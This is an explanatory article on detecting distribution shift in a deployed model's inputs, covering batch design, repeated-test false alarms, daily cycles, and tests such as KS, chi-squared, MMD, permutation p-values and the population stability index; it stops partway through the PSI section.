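# Monitoring a deployed model's inputs for distribution shift: batches, repeated tests and false alarms

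## Why repeated checks on a model's inputs produce false alarms

Input monitoring checks whether the data reaching a deployed machine-learning model still resemble the data on which its developers built or evaluated it. A model's measured accuracy holds only for inputs like those in the evaluation, and inputs change. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) mentions a hospital that buys a new scanner, a camera whose lens wears out, and users who begin to ask a language model different things. Statistically, each input is a draw from a probability distribution, which sets how often each kind of input occurs, and a shift is a change in that distribution.

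The usual monitor collects incoming data in batches, compares each batch with a stored sample of earlier data and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than a threshold. But two samples always differ a little by chance, and occasionally they differ a lot. A monitor that repeats the comparison every hour for years will therefore raise alarms when nothing has changed. Unless its operators allow for this when they set the threshold, most of the alarms may be false.

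### Why operators watch the inputs

The direct way to find out whether a model still works is to compare its answers with the correct ones, called labels, but labels tend to come late. A card issuer learns that a payment was fraudulent when the customer complains, days or weeks afterwards, and a clinical outcome can take months or years (Solozobov, 2026, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*). Some labels never come or cost too much to collect, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem in medicine. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists missing labels among the main barriers to checking that a system still works as intended.

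The inputs, by contrast, are there as soon as the request arrives. A change in them is often the first available sign of trouble.

An alarm about the inputs does not show that the model's answers have got worse. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital system in Ontario, taken before and after COVID-19 appeared. A label-free test detected the arrival of the disease, with some delay, while the classifier's overall accuracy measure hardly changed. Label-free checks can also miss changes that matter. When Solozobov injected artificial changes into a public set of about 590,000 transactions, such checks caught the changes to the transactions themselves but missed those that altered only which transactions were fraudulent. Kore and colleagues propose using an alarm as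 a trigger for labelling fresh data and measuring performance again. This is expensive, and every false alarm triggers it unnecessarily.

### One stream of requests, and the terms for monitoring it

In this example, a model receives 1,000 requests an hour, around the clock. Its operators record one number for each request, called a score, which is often the model's confidence in its answer. They also keep a reference sample, a large, fixed set of requests from a period when the model worked well, to represent normal conditions. They rescale the scores so that those in the reference sample have an average of 0 and a standard deviation (a measure of how far scores typically lie from their average) of 1. For now, we assume the reference sample is so large that its own sampling error does not matter.

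A batch is a group of consecutive inputs that the operators test together. If the model receives 1,000 inputs an hour and the operators test every hour, each batch contains 1,000 inputs.

The no-shift hypothesis is the assumption that new inputs come from the same distribution as the reference sample. Under this hypothesis, new scores in the example still average 0 in the long run, but the mean for any particular hour can differ from 0. If requests are independent, the mean of 1,000 scores has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, or about 0.032, so hourly means of 0.03 or −0.04 are ordinary.

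Operators use a two-sample test to tell ordinary differences from suspicious ones. It judges whether two sets of data could have come from the same distribution. Dolin and colleagues describe the general procedure, which is to compute a number T that measures how far apart the two samples are and reject the no-shift hypothesis if T exceeds a critical value c. Here T can be the distance of the hourly mean from 0, divided by 0.032. This choice keeps the arithmetic simple, but it would miss a change that didn't affect the mean, such as scores becoming more spread out.

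Many tests report a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the no-shift hypothesis is true. An hourly mean of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.11, so when there is no shift, chance produces a difference at least that large in about one hour out of nine. A mean of 0.08 has a p-value of about 0.011.

The operators then pick a cut-off α and raise an alarm whenever the p-value is at or below it. An alarm raised when there is no shift is a false alarm. The per-batch level, α, is the probability of a false alarm on one batch when there is no shift. With α = 0.05, the operators raise an alarm for any hour whose mean is more than 0.062 from 0.

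Power is the probability that the test raises an alarm on a batch that has shifted by a stated amount. If the true mean of the scores moves from 0 to 0.1, the hourly test at α = 0.05 has about 89% power. If the mean moves only to 0.05, the power falls to 35%.

Detection delay is the time between the start of a shift and the alarm. Suppose the smaller of those two shifts begins at nine o'clock. If the batch that closes at ten passes the test and the one that closes at eleven fails it, the delay is two hours. With a 35% chance of an alarm at each test, the average delay would be a little under three hours.

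The operators in the example will tolerate one false alarm per 2,400 hours (100 days) on average, a figure that depends on how much time and money an investigation takes. This average wait until the first false alarm, assuming no shift ever occurs, is the mean time to false alarm, which much of the literature calls the average run length.

### How the false alarms add up

A level of 0.05 sounds strict, and for a single test it is. Suppose, though, that the operators test one batch a day at that level, and that nothing ever shifts. Each day passes without an alarm with probability 0.95. If the daily tests are independent, the probability of k quiet days in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so in general

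chance of at least one false alarm in k tests = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ.

For 30 days at α = 0.05 this is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A team that set up such a monitor on the first of the month would probably be investigating a non-existent problem before the month was out. A smaller α postpones the trouble:

| Daily tests without a shift | α = 0.05 | α = 0.01 | α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 30% | 7% | 0.7% |
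| 30 | 79% | 26% | 3% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 365 | almost 100% | 97% | 31% |

Lowering α postpones false alarms but also reduces the test's power. In the hourly version of the example, lowering α from 0.05 to 0.001 cuts the chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in any one batch from 89% to 45%.

Nguyen and Wang (2026) show in *Statistical process control via p-values* that, if the tests are independent, the mean time to a false alarm is 1/α tests, which is 20 days for daily tests at α = 0.05. The wait varies widely. A monitor will probably raise its first false alarm by day 14, but about one monitor in twenty will run for 60 days without any. Two months without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that the threshold is well chosen.

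False alarms increase in proportion to the frequency of testing. Hourly tests at α = 0.05 produce a false alarm every 20 hours on average, or about 120 in the 2,400 hours in which the operators in the example wanted only one.

Real monitors seldom meet the independence condition exactly, partly because every test uses the same reference sample. If that sample is slightly unrepresentative, every later batch will look slightly off. Liu and colleagues warn that a method which treats this constant bias as evidence of a shift will raise too many false alarms. Nguyen and Wang show that if each p-value is valid on its own, the average wait for the first false alarm is at least (1 + 1/α)/2 tests, however the tests depend on one another. For daily tests at α = 0.05, that guarantees an average of at least 10.5 days, compared with 20 if the tests are independent.

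### Tests on overlapping data

Dependence is strongest when successive tests reuse the same data, as when an operator tests everything received so far each time a new input arrives. Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2020) simulated this in *Detection of Data Drift and Outliers Affecting Machine Learning Model Performance*. They drew 100 independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0, then tested whether the mean was 0 on the first 20 values, the first 21, and so on up to all 100. Each test used α = 0.05. In 22.96% of 10,000 repetitions, at least one of the 81 tests raised a false alarm.

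If the 81 tests had been independent, the formula above would have given 98.4%. The simulated figure is lower because the tests share data. The first 51 values are nearly the same sample as the first 50, so the two tests nearly always agree. The simulation still produced an average of 4.08 false rejections per sequence, close to the 81 × 0.05 = 4.05 that independent tests would give, but they were concentrated in fewer sequences, with about 18 in each sequence that had any. Someone watching one of those sequences would have seen repeated rejections when no shift had happened, and might well have taken the repetition for corroboration.

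The chance of a false alarm would rise above 23% if testing continued past the simulation's 100 values, which the example stream delivers in six minutes. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an operator who keeps testing a growing sample at a fixed α is certain to get a false alarm eventually. A stricter α lowers the chance over a short period (to 3.6% in the simulation at α = 0.005), but a false alarm is still certain if testing continues indefinitely.

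Adjusting for repeated testing can reduce false alarms but delay detection. In *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020) fed image classifiers a stream of one kind of picture, such as animals, and gradually mixed in another kind, such as plants, from the 60th batch on. They compared a two-sample test, repeated at α = 0.05 on a sliding window, with a method whose thresholds are adjusted for the repetition. Across 15 pairs of image types, with one of two distance measures, the repeated test detected the change after 12.6 batches on average and the adjusted method after 18.1. However, an average of 31.5% of the repeated test's alarms were false, while the adjusted method raised no false alarms. With the other measure, an average of 8.9% of the repeated test's alarms were false and the adjusted method again raised no false alarms, with a similar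 additional delay.

### Thresholds without a level, and shifts too small to matter

Some widely used monitors have no α. The population stability index, popular in finance, sorts values into bins and measures how much the proportions in the bins have changed. By custom, a value above 0.2 counts as a significant shift, but Solozobov notes that such rules of thumb have no known error rates. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran the index for 30 simulated days on census data with no shift. With batches of 50 records it raised an alarm on all 30 days, and with batches of 200 on an average of 1.6 days. The study is small, and some of its results for other detectors look odd (a stricter threshold left their false-alarm counts exactly the same), but the index raised too many false alarms on small batches for the choice of five random seeds to explain. Singh worries about alarm fatigue,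 in which engineers who have chased enough false alarms start to ignore the monitor or switch it off.

Tests on large batches can also raise alarms over changes too small to matter. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, observes that with enough data a test will detect any change, even a fall in accuracy from 95% to 94.999%. In the example stream of 24,000 requests a day, a daily test at α = 0.05 would flag a shift of 0.02 standard deviations on 87% of days. The distribution really has changed, so these alarms are not false in the sense defined above, but few operators would want to retrain a model over so small a shift.

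### From factories to machine learning

Factories faced the same problem in the 1920s. Walter Shewhart of Bell Labs devised the control chart, on which an inspector plots a measurement from each sample of products. If a point falls outside set limits, the inspector looks for a cause. The standard limits are three standard deviations from the centre, and *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) gives the resulting false-alarm probability as 0.27% per point. That is one false alarm in about 370 points, far better than one in 20, but on hourly batches it would still mean one about every 15 days. Shewhart's charts detect large shifts quickly and small ones slowly. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page addressed this weakness with the CUSUM, which carries evidence over from one batch to the next. In the same paper he introduced the average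 run length as a way to compare monitoring schemes.

Machine-learning researchers later borrowed these tools. Ackerman and colleagues cite a 2011 detector by Lindstrom and others that applied the Western Electric rules, a set of alarm rules for factory control charts, to a signal computed from a model's data. Dolin and colleagues cite more recent work that runs CUSUM charts on the inputs of medical AI. But researchers who borrow these tools have often neglected false alarms. Ackerman and colleagues complain that researchers tend to test detectors on streams much shorter than those in real use, and that one false alarm per 100 observations can seem good in such tests. They suggest that a trustworthy detector may need a rate as low as one per 5,000. At 1,000 requests an hour, even that rate would mean a false alarm every five hours. The target in the example is equivalent to one per 2.4 million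 requests.

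## Cutting the stream into batches

Operators decide where each batch begins and ends, which determines how many tests they run and how much data each test uses. Their choice can also cause alarms that a stricter threshold will not prevent, for instance when they compare traffic from a quiet night with traffic from an average day.

### Duration, count, overlap and sampling

A batch can have a fixed duration, such as an hour, or a fixed count, such as 1,000 requests. Batches can follow one another without overlap, or operators can use a sliding window, which drops the oldest data and takes in the newest before each test. They can also test all the traffic or only a random sample of it. Suppose six requests arrive at 9:05, 9:20, 9:40, 10:10, 11:15 and 11:50:

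| Scheme | Batches | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration of one hour | {1, 2, 3}, {4}, {5, 6} | 3 |
| Fixed count of two | {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 3 |
| Sliding window of two | {1, 2}, {2, 3}, {3, 4}, {4, 5}, {5, 6} | 5 |
| One-hour batches of a random half (here 2, 4 and 5) | {2}, {4}, {5} | 3 |

Batches that cover a fixed duration are easy to schedule and to line up with known events, such as a software release at ten o'clock. Batches with a fixed number of inputs give every test the same amount of data.

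A sliding window tests more often, so it can catch a shift sooner. Ajadi and Zwetsloot (2019), in *Should Observations be Grouped for Effective Monitoring of Multivariate Process Variability?*, simulated charts that track how widely a pair of measurements varies. They tuned every chart to average 370 observations before a false alarm. When the variance doubled, a chart using overlapping groups of ten raised an alarm after 16 observations on average, while the same chart with separate groups took 24. When the variance rose by 20%, the two took about the same time, at 156 and 157 observations. But successive tests on overlapping groups share data, so the usual formulas no longer give the right thresholds, and Ajadi and Zwetsloot had to search for them numerically.

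Sampling saves storage and computing time. Amazon's SageMaker platform lets operators choose what percentage of requests to record, and its reference page *DataCaptureConfig* recommends a lower percentage for busy models. Dataiku's *Sampling strategies for drift analysis* advises against using all the data because that can make the analysis very slow. But a 10% sample of the example stream leaves 100 requests an hour, which reduces the power to detect a shift of 0.1 at α = 0.05 from 89% to 17%. The sample also has to be random, because the first 100 requests of each hour would represent only its first six minutes.

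Operators can often avoid this loss by keeping a running summary of all requests, called a sketch. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, use the mean as an example. Each machine keeps a count and a sum, and the totals across machines or hours give the exact mean of all requests. Histograms have to be approximated, but for an error of ε a sketch needs storage of roughly 1/ε, against 1/ε² for a random sample. An error of 1% therefore takes on the order of 100 units of storage instead of 10,000. A sketch yields only the statistics its designers planned for, so Amazon's system also keeps a sample of the raw data.

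### When traffic rises and falls

Suppose the example stream averages 1,000 requests an hour, but traffic falls to 100 an hour at night and reaches 1,900 in the afternoon. The table compares two alarm rules for hourly batches. The first is the p-value rule with α = 0.05. The second is a fixed-distance rule, under which the operators raise an alarm when the batch mean is more than 0.1 from the reference mean, whatever the batch size.

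| Requests in the hour | Standard deviation of the batch mean | p-value rule: power against a shift of 0.1 | Fixed-distance rule: chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | 17% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 89% | 0.16% |
| 1,900 | 0.023 | 99% | 0.001% |

The p-value calculation accounts for batch size, so its false-alarm probability stays at 5% all day. Its power still varies with batch size, and the operators will usually miss a shift at night that they would almost certainly catch in the afternoon. The fixed-distance rule is worse, because the same threshold of 0.1 gives a false alarm in almost one night batch out of three but in only about one afternoon batch out of 77,000.

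Evidently AI's open-source monitoring library uses p-values by default when the reference sample has at most 1,000 rows. For larger reference samples, the default is a fixed threshold of this kind. The library reports drift when the distance between the reference sample and the new batch is 0.1 or more, whatever the batch's size. These distances also become noisier as batches shrink, though they aren't simple differences between means.

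An earlier system for very large datasets used only a distance, without p-values. Nigenda and colleagues decided against this because some of Amazon's customers have little traffic. Their tests estimate how likely it is that a batch came from a distribution within a chosen distance ε of the reference. This allows for sampling noise and ignores real differences too small to matter.

Lengthening the batch may not solve the problem for a model with few users. AWS's *Bias drift for models in production* warns that even a two-day window may contain too few samples for a reliable estimate. NannyML's *Chunking Considerations*, a guide to another open-source library, illustrates the noise with a model that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions. Its true accuracy is 50%, but on batches of 100 it scores 60% or more about 3% of the time.

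Fixed-count batches keep the power constant, but their duration varies. A batch of 1,000 fills in 32 minutes at the afternoon rate and ten hours at the night rate. If a fault upstream cuts off most of the traffic, the batch may not fill for days, and the operators get no test result until it does. They therefore need a separate alarm for traffic volume.

One compromise is to test on a schedule but merge quiet hours until the batch reaches a minimum size. The documentation of Seldon, a platform for deploying models, sets the minimum at 200 in one example. In the example stream, a batch of 200 would give only 29% power against a shift of 0.1, so the minimum should depend on the smallest shift the operators care about.

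### What belongs in the same batch

Process monitoring has a long-established rule for forming batches, called rational subgrouping. Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall (2024), in *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts*, explain that an unusual cause of variation should make batches differ from one another, while each batch should contain only ordinary variation. They add that applying the rule takes knowledge of the process and some common sense, and that grouping several observations does not by itself make a rational subgroup.

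Suppose 10% of the requests in the example come from a mobile app and the rest from a website, and an update to the app raises its requests' scores by 0.5. In an hourly batch of all 1,000 requests, the mean moves by only 0.05 because the other 900 requests haven't changed, and the test at α = 0.05 has 35% power. If the operators put the app's 100 requests in a separate batch, the same test has over 99% power. Separate batches require more tests, though, which means more false alarms unless the operators adjust their thresholds.

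Data from different operating conditions may also need to be separated. Zwetsloot and colleagues cite a study of machine vibration that separated normal running from maintenance and energy-saving modes before monitoring, because only vibration during normal running was of interest. For a deployed model, the equivalent might be to separate customers' requests from automated tests.

### Daily and weekly cycles

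People who use a model at 3 a.m. may ask for different things from those who use it at 3 p.m. Suppose the example stream again carries 1,000 requests an hour, but the scores average 0.15 below the all-day mean at 3 a.m. and 0.15 above it at 3 p.m. If the reference sample mixes all hours of the day, the hourly test at α = 0.05 will raise an alarm at 3 a.m. on more than 99% of nights. At α = 0.001, it will still raise one on 93% of nights.

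The batch does differ from the reference, but the operators have compared it with the wrong data. Inputs at 3 a.m. look as they always have at that hour, so there has been no shift.

They can fix this by making each batch span a whole cycle. A 24-hour batch includes each hour of the day once, so ordinary differences between hours largely cancel out. If weekends differ from weekdays, the batch has to cover seven days, but moving that window forward daily still allows a test each day. This method needs no model of the cycle and works with a modest reference sample, as long as that sample also consists of whole cycles.

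Long batches lose detail, however. If a fault raises the scores by 0.3 for a single hour, an hourly test will almost certainly detect it. Over a whole day, the same fault moves the mean by only 0.0125, and a daily test at α = 0.05 has a 49% chance of an alarm. Even then, the alarm doesn't show which hour was responsible. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out completely. Zwetsloot and colleagues note that aggregation reduces noise and the correlation between neighbouring values, but warn that too much of it discards information. It is therefore safer to store hourly summaries, because operators can merge them into days or weeks later but cannot recover the hours from a daily total.

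The alternative is to keep hourly batches and compare each one with reference data from the same hour of the week, so that a batch from 3 a.m. on Tuesday is compared with earlier Tuesdays at 3 a.m. This keeps the speed and detail of hourly testing, but it divides the reference sample into 168 parts, one for each hour. Four weeks of traffic in the example come to 672,000 requests, which leaves 4,000 for each part. The sampling error of the reference then starts to matter, and power against a shift of 0.1 falls from 89% to 81%. Each part also comes from only four days. If one of them was a public holiday, a quarter of that part is unrepresentative, and the monitor may raise a false alarm at the same hour every week.

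If the operators pool similar days, matching by hour but distinguishing only weekdays from weekends, each weekday hour has 20,000 reference requests from 20 days, and power recovers to 87%. This works if Monday mornings resemble Thursday mornings, which the operators can check in the reference data.

Clock changes complicate the matching. Nigenda and colleagues store data by Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which avoids confusion over time zones and the hours that daylight saving skips. But users follow local time, so after the clocks change, a reference matched by UTC hour will be off by an hour. Operators should therefore store times in UTC but match by local time.

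Matching suits a stream as busy as the example, but a model with 50 requests a day practically has to use whole-cycle batches. The operators in the example have a large reference sample covering many weeks. They rescale each score using the mean and standard deviation of the reference scores from the same hour and type of day. With no shift, the scores for every hour again average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and an hourly batch of 1,000 behaves as it did at the start.

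### Late records, duplicates and repeat users

A request made at 9:58 may not be in storage when a test starts at 10:00. AWS warns of such delays in the data its monitoring service collects. Losing a random selection of requests only makes the batch smaller, but if most of the missing requests come from one distant region with a slow connection, the batch will contain too few from that region, and the test may report a shift when the inputs haven't changed. Operators should assign each request to a batch by the time it was made and wait for late requests to arrive before testing. On AWS's service they can set the analysed period to end an hour before the job starts, as AWS's *ScheduleConfig* explains, though they will then detect a real shift an hour later.

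According to AWS's *Capture data from real-time endpoint*, the service stops recording requests when disk usage is high, so that monitoring doesn't interfere with inference. Even when it is set to capture 100% of requests, the data may therefore have gaps. If disks fill up mainly at busy times, those gaps will not be random.

Duplicates often arise when a program gets no reply and sends its request again. They make a batch look more informative than it is. In the extreme case, where the system records every request twice, a batch of 1,000 contains only 500 separate scores, and a test at a nominal α of 0.05 raises a false alarm 17% of the time. Operators can remove the copies if each request has a unique identifier that stays the same when a program resends it. Nigenda and colleagues already ask users to supply identifiers so that they can match predictions with labels that arrive later.

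Requests from the same user tend to resemble one another even when they aren't duplicates, and this too can cause false alarms. A simple precaution is to keep one randomly chosen request per user in each batch. However, this changes what the operators monitor, because a customer who sends 300 requests an hour then counts no more than one who sends a single request, even though the model has to serve all 300. The operators also need to apply whatever rule they choose to the reference sample, or the cleaning itself will look like a shift.

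### How production tools define batches

Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor cuts the stream into batches of fixed duration. In the 2022 design, Nigenda and colleagues stored captured requests in hourly folders and analysed them in hourly batches, which they judged long enough for convenient storage and short enough to give a useful signal. Starting every customer's job on the hour would have overloaded the service, so they added a random delay of up to 20 minutes.

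The current documentation describes the same delay but more schedules. Jobs can run hourly, every few hours, daily or once, and each can analyse a period of at most 24 hours. According to AWS's *Schedule monitoring jobs*, each job compares that period's data with baseline statistics that the user supplies. Daily batches are therefore easy to set up, but a week-long batch exceeds the limit. To compare each hour of the day with its own baseline, an operator could create 24 daily schedules, each covering one hour. The documented schedule formats have no option for particular weekdays.

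According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*, the service closed to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing customers can continue to use it. As a replacement, AWS recommends open-source solutions, several of which use the Evidently library.

The Evidently library leaves batching to its users, who supply a reference dataset and a current one for it to compare. Evidently AI's *Overview* suggests running the comparison at regular intervals, such as hourly or daily, or whenever new data arrive. Users can choose whole weeks or matched references, but they have to write the code that selects the data.

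AWS's sample code for Evidently includes a daily schedule of drift checks for models that process data in bulk. For models that answer requests immediately, it can start a check each time a new file of captured requests reaches storage. In the 2022 design, the capture system sent a file once it reached a certain size or age. If the current system works similarly, busy periods will produce more files and so more tests, and the operator has to count those tests when setting α.

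NannyML's *Chunking* describes built-in options for splitting data into batches of fixed duration, batches of fixed count, or a chosen number of equal parts. By default, NannyML makes ten equal parts. This is reasonable for reviewing a finished dataset but unsuitable for a continuous stream, because the batch size then depends on how much data the user loads. The documentation warns that 10,000 reference records and 80,000 new ones would give batches of very different sizes. Leftover records form a smaller batch at the end by default, but users can drop them or add them to the previous batch. If the monitor uses a fixed distance threshold, either option is safer than testing the smaller batch alone.

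## Comparing one batch with the reference sample

The hourly test in the example compares only means. If the standard deviation of the scores rose from 1 to 1.2 while their average stayed at 0, the test at α = 0.05 would raise an alarm in only about 10% of hours. Many inputs also aren't single numbers. Categories have no mean, and text and images usually reach a monitor as long lists of numbers. Operators therefore need other ways to measure how far a batch is from the reference sample.

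### Single numbers and categories

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two whole distributions of a single number. For every value z, it takes the share of the batch at or below z and the share of the reference sample at or below z. The statistic D is the largest gap between the two:

D = maximum over z of |F_batch(z) − F_reference(z)|.

If the reference sample is {1, 2, 3, 4} and the batch is {3, 4, 5, 6}, then half of the reference and none of the batch lie at or below 2. No other value gives a larger gap, so D = 0.5.

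With continuous scores and no shift, the distribution of D depends only on the sizes of the two samples. At α = 0.05, the threshold is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m), where n is the batch size and m is the size of the reference sample. For an hourly batch of 1,000 and a very large reference sample, the threshold is 0.043. The KS test would detect the wider spread described above in more than three-quarters of hours. But it is less powerful than the test on means against a simple change in the mean. For a shift of 0.1, its power is somewhat under 80%, compared with 89% for the test on means.

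KS needs values that have an order. In *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) give the example of how a customer applies for credit: at a branch, online or by phone. For categories like these, the usual choice is Pearson's chi-squared test. It compares the observed count O in each category with the count E that the reference sample would lead us to expect:

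X² = sum over categories of (O − E)²/E.

Suppose 70% of reference requests are in English, 20% in Spanish and 10% in other languages. A batch of 1,000 requests contains 660, 215 and 125, compared with expected counts of 700, 200 and 100, so X² = 2.29 + 1.13 + 6.25 = 9.66. With no shift, X² roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of categories), which gives a p-value of 0.008. Most of X² comes from the smallest category. The approximation is poor when expected counts are very low, so a common rule is to merge categories until each has an expected count of at least five.

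### Embeddings and other long vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, often hundreds, that a neural network uses to represent an input. Operators can run a KS test on each number separately and lower α to account for the many tests. But separate tests cannot detect a change in how the numbers relate to one another. If two of them used to rise together and now move in opposite directions, each may still have the same distribution as before.

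Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole vectors. It relies on a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two inputs are. A common kernel is exp(−d²/σ), where d is the distance between the two vectors and σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The statistic is

MMD² = average k within the batch + average k within the reference − 2 × average k between the two,

leaving out comparisons of an input with itself. If nothing has shifted, inputs in the batch resemble reference inputs as much as they resemble one another, and the terms cancel apart from noise. After a shift, the similarity between the two samples falls and the statistic rises. Take a reference sample of 0 and 1, a batch of 2 and 3, and σ = 1. The similarity within each pair is 0.368 and the average between the pairs is 0.101, so MMD² is 0.368 + 0.368 − 0.202, or about 0.53.

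For suitable kernels, including this one, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) therefore pairs a KS test on a classifier's scores with MMD on its embeddings, since the distribution of embeddings can change while the distribution of scores stays the same. MMD compares every input with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of inputs. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (Pullu, Arslan and colleagues, 2026) avoids these pairwise comparisons by using random Fourier features, which convert each input into a few hundred numbers. Comparing the averages of those numbers approximates MMD, and the computation grows only in proportion to the number of inputs.

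The operators can also train a classifier to tell the batch from the reference sample. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) called this approach relatively unexplored in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*. The operators take equal numbers of inputs from each, train on half of them and measure accuracy on the other half. With no shift, the classifier can only guess. If they hold out 1,000 inputs, guessing gives an average accuracy of 50% with a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at α = 0.05. The training half can't be used for the test, which is why *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) considers the method unsuitable for small datasets. The method's advantage is that, after an alarm, the operators can look at the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigned to the new batch.

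### Turning a distance into a p-value

Formulas give the thresholds for KS and chi-squared, but MMD has no equally convenient one. A permutation test can produce a p-value for any distance:

1. Compute the distance T between the batch and the reference sample.
2. Pool all the inputs, pick n of them at random to serve as a pretend batch, and treat the rest as the reference.
3. Compute the distance again.
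4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 w times, and count the number of times b that the shuffled distance is at least T.
5. The p-value is (b + 1)/(w + 1).

If nothing has shifted, the real batch is a random selection from the pool, and T should be typical of the shuffled distances. In the four-value example, there are six ways to choose the pretend batch. The real split and the one that swaps the batch with the reference both give 0.53, and the other four give less, so trying all six gives a p-value of 2/6. With two values on each side, even an extreme batch could not give a lower p-value.

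The added 1s count the real arrangement as one of the shuffles, as *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) explains. Many programs leave them out and report b/w. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that this raises the false-alarm rate, and the error matters most at strict levels. The operators in the example want one false alarm per 2,400 hourly tests, or an α of about 0.0004. With 1,000 shuffles, b/w falls below that level only when it is zero, which happens by chance in one batch out of 1,001, so they would get more than twice as many false alarms as they intended. With the correct formula and 1,000 shuffles, the p-value could never fall below 1/1,001, so the monitor would never raise an alarm. The operators need at least 2,399 shuffles for an alarm to be possible at their chosen level.

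Reshuffling every hour takes a lot of computation. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* instead sets its MMD threshold once, from 1,000 shuffles of reference embeddings. An operator whose batches vary in size would need a separate threshold for each size.

Permutation also requires the inputs to be exchangeable when there is no shift, which means their order carries no information. Requests that come in bursts from the same user break this condition. Shuffling scatters each user's requests over both groups, so the shuffled distances are too small and the real batch looks unusual. Shuffling whole users instead of single requests avoids the problem if the users are independent.

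### Which data to compare

In *Failing Loudly*, the best-known comparison of these methods, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) examined both what to monitor and which test to use. They used two standard image collections, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and altered the test images in ten ways. Some changes added noise or rotated and shifted the images, others removed some or all of the examples of one class, and one made tiny adversarial edits designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and applied them to 10%, 50% or 100% of the images. They ran each detector on 10 to 10,000 images at α = 0.05 and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

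Besides the raw pixels, they tried several compressed versions of each image. One was the list of class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. Another came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers. They tried both trained and untrained autoencoders. The table gives the share of shifts that some of the combinations detected.

| Data and test | 10 images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
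|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities, KS on each | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| Raw pixels, KS on each | 3% | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| Untrained autoencoder, MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Predicted class only, chi-squared | 3% | 22% | 46% | 57% |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The class probabilities did best overall and, conveniently, a deployed classifier already computes them. Reducing them to the single most likely class lost much of the information. Rabanser and colleagues were also surprised to find that separate KS tests did about as well as MMD, even with a heavy correction for the number of tests.

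Sample size mattered as much as method. When run on class probabilities from 1,000 images, the KS tests detected 96% of the large shifts but only 40% of the small ones. The study used only images, and each detector made a single decision, so the results are little help in predicting false alarms over months of traffic. A shift can also leave the model's outputs unchanged, and no test on those outputs will detect it.

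Later work has mostly kept to the same methods. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) uses tests on model outputs and MMD on image features, and avoids methods that need a new model for every batch. With the classifier method, an hourly monitor would have to train 24 classifiers a day.

Pullu and colleagues first reproduced the KS and MMD results from *Failing Loudly* to within three to five percentage points on average. They then injected artificial changes into a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. With the stronger changes and a calibrated threshold, MMD with random Fourier features flagged 80.4% of the altered segments and 3.2% of the unaltered ones. Separate KS tests flagged every segment, altered or not. The table contained identifier-like columns, which always looked different from the reference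 because of how the researchers sampled the data. Dropping such columns before testing is an obvious precaution. When the changes affected at most 0.57% of rows, neither MMD nor the other distributed method they tried was reliable.

MMD can miss a change in a single feature, because a distance computed over all the features can dilute it. When Singh shifted only people's ages, one of 14 features, MMD with its default kernel almost never detected the change, while KS detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days. It therefore makes sense to run KS on the model's outputs and a few important features, and to add MMD on embeddings for changes that those tests can't detect.

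### The population stability index

For the population stability index (PSI), let pᵢ be the share of the batch in bin i and qᵢ the share of the reference sample:

PSI = sum over bins of (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ).

According to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, the name and first cut-offs of the population stability index (PSI) come from Edward Lewis's 1994 book on credit scoring. Lewis treated values below 0.10 as harmless and values above 0.25 as a material change. Software often uses 0.2 instead, and Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* describes that value as a severe difference.

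Chance alone can produce PSI values of this size when batches are small. With ten equally common bins and a batch of 50, the count in each bin has a mean of five and a standard deviation of 2.1. If one bin gets eight inputs, another gets two and the rest get exactly five, PSI is 0.08.

Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, set out to supply the error rates that these cut-offs lacked. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the approximation for the case of no shift:

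PSI ≈ (1/n + 1/m) × a chi-squared variable with (number of bins − 1) degrees of freedom.

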